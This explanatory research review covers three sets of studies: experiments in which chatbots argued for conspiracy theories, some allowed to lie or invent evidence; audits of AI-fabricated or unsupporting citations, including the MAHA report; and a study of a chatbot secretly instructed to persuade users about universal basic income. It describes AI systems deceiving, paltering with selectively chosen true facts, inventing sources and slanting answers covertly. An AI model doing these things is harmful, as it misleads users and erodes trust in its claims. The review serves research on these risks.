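The first three studies used GPT-4o. Study 1 used a version with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. Study 3 used the standard version but instructed it to be truthful. Study 4 compared newer models.

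### Similar changes in both directions

| Study | Rise in belief after arguments for the theory | Fall in belief after arguments against it | Average accuracy of claims for | Average accuracy of claims against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safeguards removed, lying allowed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| 2: standard model, lying allowed | about 12 | about 13 | 77 | 89 |
| 3: standard model, told to be truthful | 4.55 | about 11 | 90 | 91 |

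The accuracy scores (out of 100) come from an earlier version of the paper, which scored about 40 claims per conversation.

In the first two studies, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, and the small differences could be due to chance. OpenAI's safeguards also made no detectable difference, as the standard model argued for the theories just as readily.

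The arguments for conspiracy theories were no less persuasive than the arguments against them, though they contained more false claims. In Study 1, 19.7% of the claims supporting a theory scored below 40, the paper's cut-off for a false claim, compared with 10.0% of the claims against.

These three studies had no control group, so each figure is a change from people's own first ratings. If rating a theory twice raised belief by 2 points on its own, the real effects in Study 1 would be a rise of 11.6 points and a fall of 14.1, and the two effects would be less equal in size than they appear. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups would stay the same.

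Very large changes were more common after debunking. In Study 1, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory lowered their rating by at least 40 points, while 8% of those who heard the case for it raised theirs by that much. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But a rating that starts at 55 can fall by 55 points and rise by only 45, which could account for some of the difference.

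Participants also thought more highly of the AI that argued for conspiracy theories. In Study 1, they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them something new, compared with 5.14. They found it more collaborative and no more biased. Their trust in AI in general rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. The pattern was the same in Study 2. People have probably heard the official account of 9/11 many times and a detailed case against it much less often, so the misleading AI may have had more new information to give them.

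The equal effects may be limited to people who are unsure. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had advisers argue for right or wrong answers to questions about physics, logic and probability. In their fourth experiment, participants were on average 90% confident in the answer the adviser tried to change. GPT-5 persuaded them 78% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 63% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. Across all four experiments, arguments for right answers were more persuasive than arguments for wrong ones only when people were already very confident. People can also test an argument about physics by thinking it through, which is rarely possible with a claim about a secret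 government document.

### What the truth instruction changed

In Study 3, GPT-4o had to use accurate and truthful arguments, even when it was supporting a false theory. The share of its claims supporting conspiracy theories that were false fell to 5.9%. This isn't strictly comparable with the 19.7% above, because the final version of the paper counts only concrete claims. Belief in the conspiracy theories rose less than before, by 4.55 points, while debunking worked about as well as it had earlier.

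The rise was smaller partly because GPT-4o declined to support the theory or argued against it in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support it. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model had often begun by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

The model's arguments were also weaker when it did support the theory. If *x* is the average rise in those conversations, then:

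0.85 × *x* + 0.15 × (−14.4) = 4.55

*x* = (4.55 + 2.16) / 0.85 ≈ 7.9

Belief therefore rose by about 8 points when the model complied, compared with about 12 in Study 2. Weaker arguments account for about 4 points of the total drop of about 7.5, and the conversations in which the model declined or switched sides account for a little over 3.

The earlier version of the paper reports that the effect in complying conversations was 67% smaller than in Study 2, but this doesn't fit its other figures. A 67% reduction would leave a rise of about 4 points when the model complied, and an overall average rise of only about 1 point. The 67% is probably the share of the effect that remained.

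The split also depends on how the researchers identified compliance. They used a language model to judge whether a reply was an attempt to persuade, a method from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025). It agreed with human judges 84% of the time. According to their methods section, they judged only the AI's first reply. Some conversations in which the AI later changed sides may therefore have counted as compliance, which would make its arguments look weaker than they were.

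The theories that GPT-4o declined to support may also have been unusually easy to debunk. To allow for this, the researchers generated opening replies for and against each theory and kept only the theories that the model would argue both ways. Among these, arguments for the theory were 3.2 points less persuasive than arguments against it (95% interval 0.2 to 6.1). Arguing the true side was therefore more persuasive, though the advantage may have been very small.

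Studies 2 and 3 used different groups of people, so the comparison isn't randomized. The makeup of the groups probably doesn't explain the gap in results, though, because debunking worked about equally well in both. A bigger concern is that Study 2 explicitly allowed lying and Study 3 forbade it, so adding a truth instruction to a chatbot with neither rule might make less difference.

In the earlier UK experiment, telling Llama to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. But that instruction barely changed Llama's accuracy, while the truth instruction raised the average accuracy of claims for conspiracy theories from 77 to 90. The topics also matter, because most policy debates have plenty of true evidence on both sides, so a model can argue well without inventing any. A false conspiracy theory has much less true evidence to support it, so made-up documents or laboratory results may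 be more useful. The truth instruction may also have made GPT-4o sound more hesitant, which could have weakened its arguments regardless of how many claims were false.

### How true claims support a false conclusion

Even when the model was told to be truthful, belief rose by about 8 points when it argued for the theory. With 12 or 13 concrete claims per conversation, an error rate of 5.9% means an average of less than one false claim per conversation. In the most accurate quarter of the conversations supporting a theory, belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in Studies 1, 2 and 3. The studies did not randomly assign accuracy, but these results suggest that a misleading argument doesn't need many false claims.

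Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) distinguish it from both lying and misleading someone by staying silent. In one of their examples, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate for a job. While negotiating the offer, the recruiter tells the candidate that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. Both numbers are true, but they falsely suggest that someone else could easily take the job.

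A well-known argument about 9/11 works the same way. It uses three true claims to suggest that explosives brought down the World Trade Center:

| Claim | True? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steel melts at about 1,500°C | Yes | Steel loses about half its strength at around 600°C, so a building can collapse without any of it melting |
| Fires fed by jet fuel reach only about 1,000°C | Yes | That is hot enough to weaken steel severely |
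| A third tower collapsed that day, although no plane hit it | Yes | Falling debris set it on fire, and it burned for about seven hours |

A fact-checking pipeline would give all three claims high scores and report an error rate of 0%. It scores only claims that appear in the text, so it would miss the omitted facts in the right-hand column. It may not check the conclusion either, because Costello and colleagues set inferences aside before scoring, and "explosives must have brought the towers down" is an inference. If a pipeline did score the conclusion, it would count as one false claim among four, with the same weight as a wrong date.

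Someone who learns a relevant fact may reasonably move a few points towards believing a theory. But the chatbot picks only facts that support one side, and a person who assumes they are a fair sample will move too far.

Models can also slant an argument while including nearly all the facts. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models 160 invented scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting people to buy a financial product. The summaries with a goal still included about 99% of the facts on each side, but they tended to put the favourable facts earlier and use wording that favoured the institution. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

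Giannouris and colleagues measured the wording by having a language model score the presentation of each fact as 1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against it. The average score was 0.20 higher when the model writing the summary had a goal, equivalent to one fact in five going from neutral to favourable. All 12 models showed a clear shift. Checking these summaries for missing facts would reveal almost nothing wrong. The scores don't measure how far the changes in wording would move a reader's opinion, though.

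Giving an automatic checker a special verdict for such cases may not be enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested AI judges that could label a claim "conflicting" if it was literally true but left out context that would change the impression it gave. The judges used this kind of verdict too rarely. They also saw only one claim at a time, with evidence already collected. To check a whole political argument, a model would first have to work out what evidence was missing.

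### Which models refuse

In Study 4, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people, while the three other newer models complied. In a separate test, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. Earlier models from the same companies had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This test used simulated conversations and measured whether models tried to persuade, so it doesn't show how persuasive they were.

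GPT-5.2 seems to have refused much more often than GPT-5.1, but the two tests used different instructions, so the new version may not explain the whole difference. Newer models aren't always more cautious: successive releases of Gemini Pro varied in how readily they argued for harmful positions, with no overall trend. Companies have since replaced all these models, and the newer models would need their own tests.

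Refusing is also of little use for ordinary political questions. A chatbot has good reason to refuse to convince someone that the moon landing was fake, but a request for the case against rent caps is legitimate, and the answer can still mislead by using true figures selectively. An instruction to be truthful applies to both requests, but Study 3 suggests that it doesn't stop a model from choosing facts selectively.

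### Correcting the false beliefs

Everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy theory had a second conversation soon afterwards. They learned that the AI had misled them, and another AI, which could read the whole first conversation, corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 17.7 points in Study 1 and 14.6 in Study 2, ending below its level before the first conversation in both studies.

However, people may still have believed the theory more than if they had heard only the debunking. In Study 1, those who heard the case for a theory and then the correction ended about 4 to 6 points below their first rating, depending on the calculation, while those who talked only with the debunking AI ended 12 points below theirs. Study 1 was not designed for this comparison, and the correction had a narrower task than the debunking conversation, so the difference is only a hint that the misleading arguments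 still affected people's beliefs after the correction.

Belief also fell substantially after the correction in Study 3, where the first AI had made few false claims. The correcting AI may have supplied the context that the first one left out, or people may have changed their minds because they learned that the first AI's arguments were meant to mislead them. Future studies could separate these explanations by giving some people only the missing context and telling others only that the arguments were meant to mislead.

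Outside an experiment, misled users rarely get a correction this quick and detailed. The researchers had good ethical reasons to correct everyone straight away, but as a result the studies can't show how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

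## Reports with long reference lists: invented sources and sources that do not support the claim

In May 2025 the US government's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, a group of senior officials led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a 73-page report on chronic illness in American children, with more than 500 references. Kennedy said the report used "gold-standard" science. A week later, reporters found that several of the studies it cited did not exist.

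A claim with a full reference should be easier to check than one a chatbot attributes only to "a 2021 study". AI systems that search the web and write long reports now usually cite real sources, but those sources still often do not support the claims attached to them.

### What reporters found in the MAHA report

The online news outlet NOTUS first revealed the problem in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, which found that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of a paper on teenagers' anxiety, said she had not written it. She told ABC News the same, according to *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies* (McDuffie and Benadjaoud, 2025). The lung specialist Harold Farber denied writing a paper on asthma drugs, and a search for its exact title led only to the MAHA report. A spokesperson for Robert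 Findling's university said that Findling, a psychiatric researcher, had not written the article on drug advertising listed under his name.

In a PolitiFact fact-check, *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, Tuquero (2025) lists four titles that don't exist and three real articles that the report mischaracterized. Some references were hard to classify because they garbled a real work, so the count depends on who is counting. For example, the report cited one news article about school recess twice, under two different names, neither of them the author's.

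NOTUS also asked researchers whose papers did exist whether the report had described them correctly:

| What the report claimed | What the cited study covered |
|---|---|
| Therapy alone works as well as psychiatric drugs, or better | Antidepressants compared with each other and with placebo, but not with therapy |
| Antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose by 800% between 1993 and 2009 | An eightfold increase between 1995 and 2005 |
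| Screens disrupt children's sleep | College students, in a different journal from the one named |

The middle row contains two mistakes. The years are wrong, and if prescriptions rose to eight times their earlier level, they rose by 700%. Neither mistake changes the general point that prescriptions rose sharply. The therapy reference is much worse, since the study is unrelated to the claim.

### The evidence that AI was involved

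The Washington Post found the text "oaicite" in some of the MAHA report's web addresses (story reprinted in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*). ChatGPT users have seen the same text in its output. This is strong evidence that AI supplied at least some of the references, because it is hard to explain how the text got into a government report unless somebody copied links from ChatGPT.

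The markers are weaker evidence that AI invented the missing studies, since one of them was in the link to a real *New York Times* article about baby formula. The evidence for invention is mainly the false references themselves, which had plausible titles, respected journals and realistic identifiers. Some also named real researchers who work on the topic. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told Tuquero that this is typical of AI. AI probably did invent the studies, but confirming that would require the drafts or chat records, which the government has not published. The markers also don't show whether AI wrote any of the report's text.

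Repeated footnotes and dead links are even weaker signs of AI use. The Post found that at least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once and that at least 21 links were dead. In a letter to Kennedy, House Democrats treat the dead links as evidence of AI use (Lynch, 2025). But just under half of the footnotes had links, so roughly 8% of the links were dead, and careless copying or websites moving or deleting pages could explain that.

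The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues". When reporters asked whether the authors had used AI, she referred them to the health department. The department said it had corrected "minor citation and formatting errors" and that the substance was unchanged. Firstpost reported that the government gave no details of how the mistakes had happened. A formatting error might explain a wrong issue number, but it would not explain a citation to a paper that its supposed author never wrote.

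### The corrected version

The government replaced all seven missing sources within hours, and NOTUS counted at least 18 changed references in total. Some of the new sources were real but still didn't support the report's claims. For the claim about therapy, the new source was an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who said it covered only adults and couldn't be used for adolescents.

The original version also stated that doctors overprescribed drugs in an estimated 25–40% of mild asthma cases. The new version dropped the figure, kept a general claim about overprescription and cited a real paper by Farber. That paper used 2011–2015 data from a single insurance programme for low-income patients in Texas. Farber had already told NOTUS that applying it to the whole country took "a tremendous leap of faith".

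A reader comparing the two versions would see that a genuine reference had replaced an invented one and might reasonably think the problem was solved. The change log would not have helped either, because although the authors had marked their corrections in the document earlier in the week, they stopped and removed the old notes as more errors came to light.

A year later, the health department had similar trouble with documents inviting applications for teen pregnancy prevention grants. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that of seven articles cited there, two appeared to be invented and three were not in the journals named. Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is again an inference from how they looked. His *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) temporarily stops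 the department from carrying out its new grant policy. Techdirt's headline, that a court told the department to stop using AI, goes further than the order.

### Checking a reference in four steps

A *citation audit* checks references one at a time, in steps that each take longer than the last. Once a reference fails a step, the only reason to continue is to look for a better source.

1. Does the link or identifier open? Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the article's page.
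2. Is it the work named? The title, authors, journal and year should match.
3. Does the work support the sentence? The checker has to find the relevant passage and compare the population, place, period and strength of the claim.
4. Is the figure copied correctly? This includes the unit, the dates and whether a change is in per cent or percentage points.

The report cited Keyes, for example, for the claim that about 20–25% of adolescents reported symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% reported symptoms of depression, with much higher rates among girls. Tuquero checked the original reference and looked up its replacement, a 2024 report from the health policy organization KFF.

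| Step | Original reference | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Does it open? | No, the DOI leads to an error page | Yes |
| Is it the work named? | No, a title search finds nothing and the journal issue has a different article in that place | Yes |
| Does it support the sentence? | Nothing to read | Yes for the two overall rates |
| Are the figures right? | Nothing to compare | 21% for anxiety and 17% for depression, both within the stated ranges |

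So the reference was invented, but the two main figures were about right. Tuquero's comparison doesn't cover the part about girls. A model may have learned a roughly correct figure from many texts without retaining their sources.

The third step needs the most judgement. A study of Texas patients gives some support to a claim about American patients, and checkers can disagree about whether that is enough. An audit should therefore allow for partial support. It should also count separately any sources the checker couldn't read, such as those behind a paywall.

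Audits also differ in what they count. *Citation recall* is the share of claims that their cited sources support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a report makes ten claims with 20 citations. If the cited sources support eight of the claims, recall is 80%. If only ten of the citations support their claims, precision is 50%. Adding more sources to every sentence can raise recall even when many of the added sources don't support the claim.

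### How often AI systems invent links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, automated the first step. They tested links from ten AI systems that had answered research questions about subjects such as finance, science and technology. Two were *deep research agents*, which run many searches and write a long report with references. The other eight were chatbots with web search.

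If a link failed, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a dead link with an archived copy as a real page that had since disappeared, and one without a copy as probably invented. The table shows five of the ten systems:

| System | Links that failed | Links probably invented |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
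| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Across all ten, between 3% and 13% of links were probably invented. Rao and colleagues describe their estimates as conservative, partly because they didn't count a page as a failure if it blocked their software. But the archive doesn't save every page, so some of the "invented" links may once have worked.

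The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the search chatbots. Gemini's agent accounts for the whole difference. It supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, while OpenAI's agent invented links at a lower rate than the chatbots' average. How a developer builds a system therefore seems to matter more than whether it writes long reports. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may be limited to links it has visited, but they couldn't inspect the system to confirm this.

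Long reference lists still contain more bad links in total. Gemini's agent gave an average of 113 links per question, of which about 15 were probably invented. OpenAI's gave an average of 41, of which one or two were probably invented.

In a second test, with 168,021 links from three models, the failure rates were 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The failures include real pages that had disappeared. For some models, the rate varied widely by subject, and Claude's links failed 4.0% of the time in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare.

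All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the problem is fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave the three models from the second test a tool for checking their own links, the share that clearly failed dropped below 1%. GPT-5.1's share fell from 16.0% to 0.6% on this test's questions. The tool couldn't classify between 10% and 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it, but a later check with a real browser found most of these were fine. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

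The tool tests only whether a page exists, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with any live page on the same subject.

### How often real sources fail to support the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked whether the papers cited by AI agents existed and supported the agents' claims. The agents had access to research databases and answered unsolved biomedical questions. Agents tested on these questions include Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Of 4,863 citations, only 0.7% led to no real paper, but 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that did not support the claim.

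In one answer about the long-term safety of COVID-19 vaccines, a model wrote that efficacy had stayed at about 91%. The figure was roughly correct and the answer named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to another real paper, an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

Another AI model judged whether each paper supported its claim, and no medical experts have checked its verdicts. When a model from a different developer judged the papers, the rate of papers found not to support their claims fell from 15.9% to 10.6%. The true rate could be outside this range if both models make the same mistakes, a problem that also affects the scoring of claims without citations. But even the lower rate is about 15 times the rate of invented papers.

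The 0.7% may not apply to other subjects. Biomedicine has excellent public databases that give every paper its own number, and the agents could search them directly. Jeong contrasts this result with *ResearchMath*, a 2026 study of mathematical writing in which nearly 54% of the references were fabricated. Political arguments fall somewhere in between, since they cite official statistics and journal articles but also think-tank reports, news stories and web pages that change.

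The closest results for politics come from DeepTRACE, an audit that included debate-style questions. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its findings: citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems, and deep research agents often gave one-sided and overconfident answers. The low rates may partly reflect the questions, because a source rarely states outright that "rent caps do more harm than good." A writer arguing for that conclusion has to stretch the source or leave the claim uncited.

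### What an existence check misses

Existence is the easiest property of a reference to check, so it is the one that readers, editors and software are most likely to check. With Jeong's rates, the check finds very little. Out of 1,000 references:

| | Number | Does an existence check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 7 | Yes |
| Real, but doesn't support the claim | 158 | No |
| Real, and supports the claim | 835 | – |

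Opening every link catches 7 of the 165 bad references, or about 4%. This check lowers the chance that a reference is bad from 16.5% to 15.9% if the reference passes. An editor who has opened every link in such a report has learned almost nothing about whether the references support the text, but will probably feel much more confident in them.

Using the second judge's figure of 10.6%, the chance falls from 11.2% to 10.6%, so the conclusion is the same. The conclusion would be different for a system that invents many references. If half are invented, as in the mathematical writing, checking that the references exist is by far the most useful first step.

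Jeong hypothesizes that a real but irrelevant paper may be more dangerous than an invented one because readers are more inclined to trust it. This is plausible because an invented paper is also easier to expose. Once a reporter can't find a cited paper, the error is beyond dispute, and the White House had to replace all seven missing sources the same day. If the paper is real, critics have to explain what it covered and why that isn't enough to support the claim, and the writer can accuse them of quibbling.

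### Where the errors enter

When a chatbot writes from memory, it produces references as it does the rest of its text, by predicting what is likely to come next. It can therefore combine the name of a real epidemiologist, a leading journal and a suitable title into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Etzioni says models are especially prone to inventing a reference when someone asks them to support a particular point.

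Web search reduces this problem but brings another. Rasheed and colleagues explain that search tools often rank pages by how similar their wording is to the query. A search for "rent caps reduce construction" will therefore return studies that mention rent caps and construction, including those that found no reduction. A model that decides on a claim first and then looks for a source can easily cite one that is about the right subject but does not support the claim.

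In deep research agents, mistakes can also enter as information passes from one part of the system to the next. A typical system has a *searcher* that extracts or summarizes pages, a *researcher* that turns the results into notes, and an *orchestrator* that assembles the final report. Here is how one invented figure might change along the way:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| City web page | Norbridge issued 2,000 building permits in 2019 and 1,380 in 2020 |
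| Searcher's summary | Permits fell by 31% in the first year of the rent cap (source: city web page) |
| Researcher's note | Permits fell by 31% under the rent cap (source: city web page) |
| Final report | Rent caps cut building by 31% and discourage tenants from moving (source: tenant survey) |

The researcher dropped "in the first year". The orchestrator then turned a fall in one city into an effect of rent caps in general, merged it with another finding and cited only that finding's source. Someone who opens the tenant survey will find a real document about rent caps in Norbridge, but nothing about permits.

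Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for such mistakes in the top three systems on an open-source leaderboard in May 2026. They sampled up to about 200 sentences from each part of each system and compared them with the information that part had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if the information didn't support it, if it relied on material with no source, or if it lacked some or all of the citations it needed.

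| Part of the system | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracting passages | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, writing summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Summarizing one page at a time was fairly safe. AI-Q's searcher made far more mistakes than the others because it summarized all the results of a search together. TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, had a mistake in nearly every sentence its orchestrator wrote. (MS-Agent also has a separate part that writes the chapters, with a mistake rate of 61.6%.)

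These percentages count true sentences with missing citations, and sentences that never reach the final report, as mistakes, so they are not rates of false claims. Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q's finished reports to their origin and found that 84.7% had started with the orchestrator, although the system's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims that its information didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes.

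An AI model did the classifying here too. It agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences between parts mean little. The tests covered only 20 research questions. Still, the results suggested two repairs, and both helped. The team told the orchestrator not to use information without a source, and gave it the original passages instead of the researcher's notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 percentage points, with no loss of quality in the reports.

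The gain is modest, and better citations do nothing to stop a system from selecting evidence for one side.

### How readers respond to citations

People in the debating experiments mostly did not notice when a persuader's claims were false. Readers can use a citation to check a claim, but seeing one can also lead them to think they do not need to.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with no citations, one citation or five. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

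The researchers chose which citations people saw, so the citations very probably caused the extra trust. The effect of checking is less clear because participants chose whether to check. Opening a random source may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied a more natural setting, in which users put their own questions to two AI systems with web search, saw the answers side by side and could vote for the better one. In about 12,000 votes, answers with more citations tended to win. Citations irrelevant to the claim helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported the claim.

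The two results seem to conflict. If checking lowers trust, irrelevant citations should reduce an answer's votes, but they hardly did. The simplest explanation is that few voters opened the sources. In that case a citation works as what Petty and Cacioppo call a cue. Readers accept it as a sign of careful work without weighing it, so an irrelevant citation looks the same as a good one. The kind of irrelevance probably matters too. Anyone who opens a random source can see immediately that it is wrong, but an irrelevant page found by a search engine is usually about the right subject, so a reader who only skims it may not notice the problem.

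The votes are also weaker evidence of cause and effect, because nobody randomly assigned the number of citations, and an answer with many sources may be more thorough in other ways. Nor do votes measure trust directly, since someone can prefer one of two answers and still doubt it. So the experiment is better evidence that citations increase trust, and the votes suggest that the effect carries over to questions people actually want answered.

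Readers seem to open sources very rarely. Chapekis and Lieb (2025) examined the March 2025 web browsing of 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center analysis *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in just 1% of visits. The rate for a long political report could be much higher, because many searches are for trivial facts that people wouldn't bother to check. But opening a source is only the first of the four steps, and people who do it may not look for the relevant passage.

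A reader can learn a lot about a reference list by checking a few of its references properly. If 15.9% of a report's references don't support their claims and the errors fall at random, reading five sources chosen at random gives a 58% chance of finding at least one bad reference, and reading ten raises it to 82%. Random choice is best for judging the whole list, but a reader who mainly wants to know whether to believe the conclusion is better off starting with the two or three references it depends on most.

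## Effects beyond one conversation: behaviour, repeated use and warnings

Researchers arranged nearly all the conversations in the earlier experiments, paying people to take part, setting the topic and telling the chatbot which side to argue. In ordinary use, people bring their own questions, and few of these are political. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) cite Anthropic figures from late September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterms. About 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind.

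### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

Velez and colleagues built their own general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. The experiment's topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.

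| Group | People | Next eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of UBI | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Ordinary chatbot | Argued openly against the person's view of UBI |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary chatbot | About autumn |

The chatbot's hidden instruction allowed it to raise UBI only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in one or two sentences. The researchers chose the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up in conversations about jobs, money or automation. They paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations, on any subject.

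Even so, the chatbot rarely had occasion to bring up UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested economic topics to everyone's home page, and by the end the share had reached 60%. People in the stealth group averaged about 65 conversations each, and UBI came up in about two of them (3.4%).

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
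|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

If ratings on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the overt conversation's effect is 9 points, close to the average in the UK experiments, and the stealth effect is less than one point. Velez and colleagues call the stealth effect statistically significant because they had planned a test for movement in one direction only, but the ordinary 95% interval just touches zero. None of their weekly surveys detected an effect.

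### Why the stealth effect was so small

The lack of opportunities to argue the assigned side explains only part of the difference. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing that side by 51 percentage points. If it influenced only those people, its effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

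A passing mention is also a much weaker argument than a whole conversation. In a typical stealth conversation that raised UBI, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. Participants in the stealth group therefore each read very roughly 120 words about UBI in eight weeks, too few to contain dozens of statistics.

Timing also favoured the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Some people in the stealth group had last seen UBI mentioned weeks before the final survey, and persuasive effects in other experiments shrank greatly over months. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received it was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the overt effect. This is only weak evidence that timing mattered, since people who talked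 about the economy the day before a survey may differ from those who did not. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect would have lasted.

An earlier test on the same platform more closely resembles someone asking a chatbot about rent caps. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240), and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden slant had a clear effect when people were already discussing the subject, but it was less than half the effect of the overt conversation about UBI.

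The main experiment is good evidence that a company could not achieve much by slipping an occasional sentence about one policy into unrelated conversations. It provides little evidence about people who ask a political question and get a long answer full of figures. The effect might have been larger if the researchers had trained the model to persuade or let it raise the subject more often. On the other hand, opinions about UBI are relatively easy to change, and opinions on a subject like abortion would probably have moved less. Abortion also came up in only 0.04% of the participants' conversations.

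Some people noticed that something was wrong. On five-point scales, the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias. The stealth group was also slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, though their trust and actual use did not measurably fall. A more forceful version would be easier to detect for users and for outside auditors who compare a chatbot's answers over time.

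### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions matters less if they don't act on them. In two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people would act by having chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the voting system. To sign, people had to enter a name and email address on a separate page, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

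In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, talking to the persuading chatbot raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points over a control group. In the second, with 9,950 people, the increase was 19.7 points. Participants also donated an average of 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They could also raise money for the organization behind the petition by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The chatbot added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. Getting people to do something tedious may be much harder than getting them to fill in a form.

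The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Both correlations are very imprecise because they are based on so few points. Assuming the points are independent, the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong link is still possible.

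The comparison between instructions is better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random. The table compares the effect of an information prompt about the issue, like the one in the earlier UK experiments, with those of the other prompts.

| | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: support for the petition (standard deviations) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| First experiment: signing (percentage points) | 12 | 13 |
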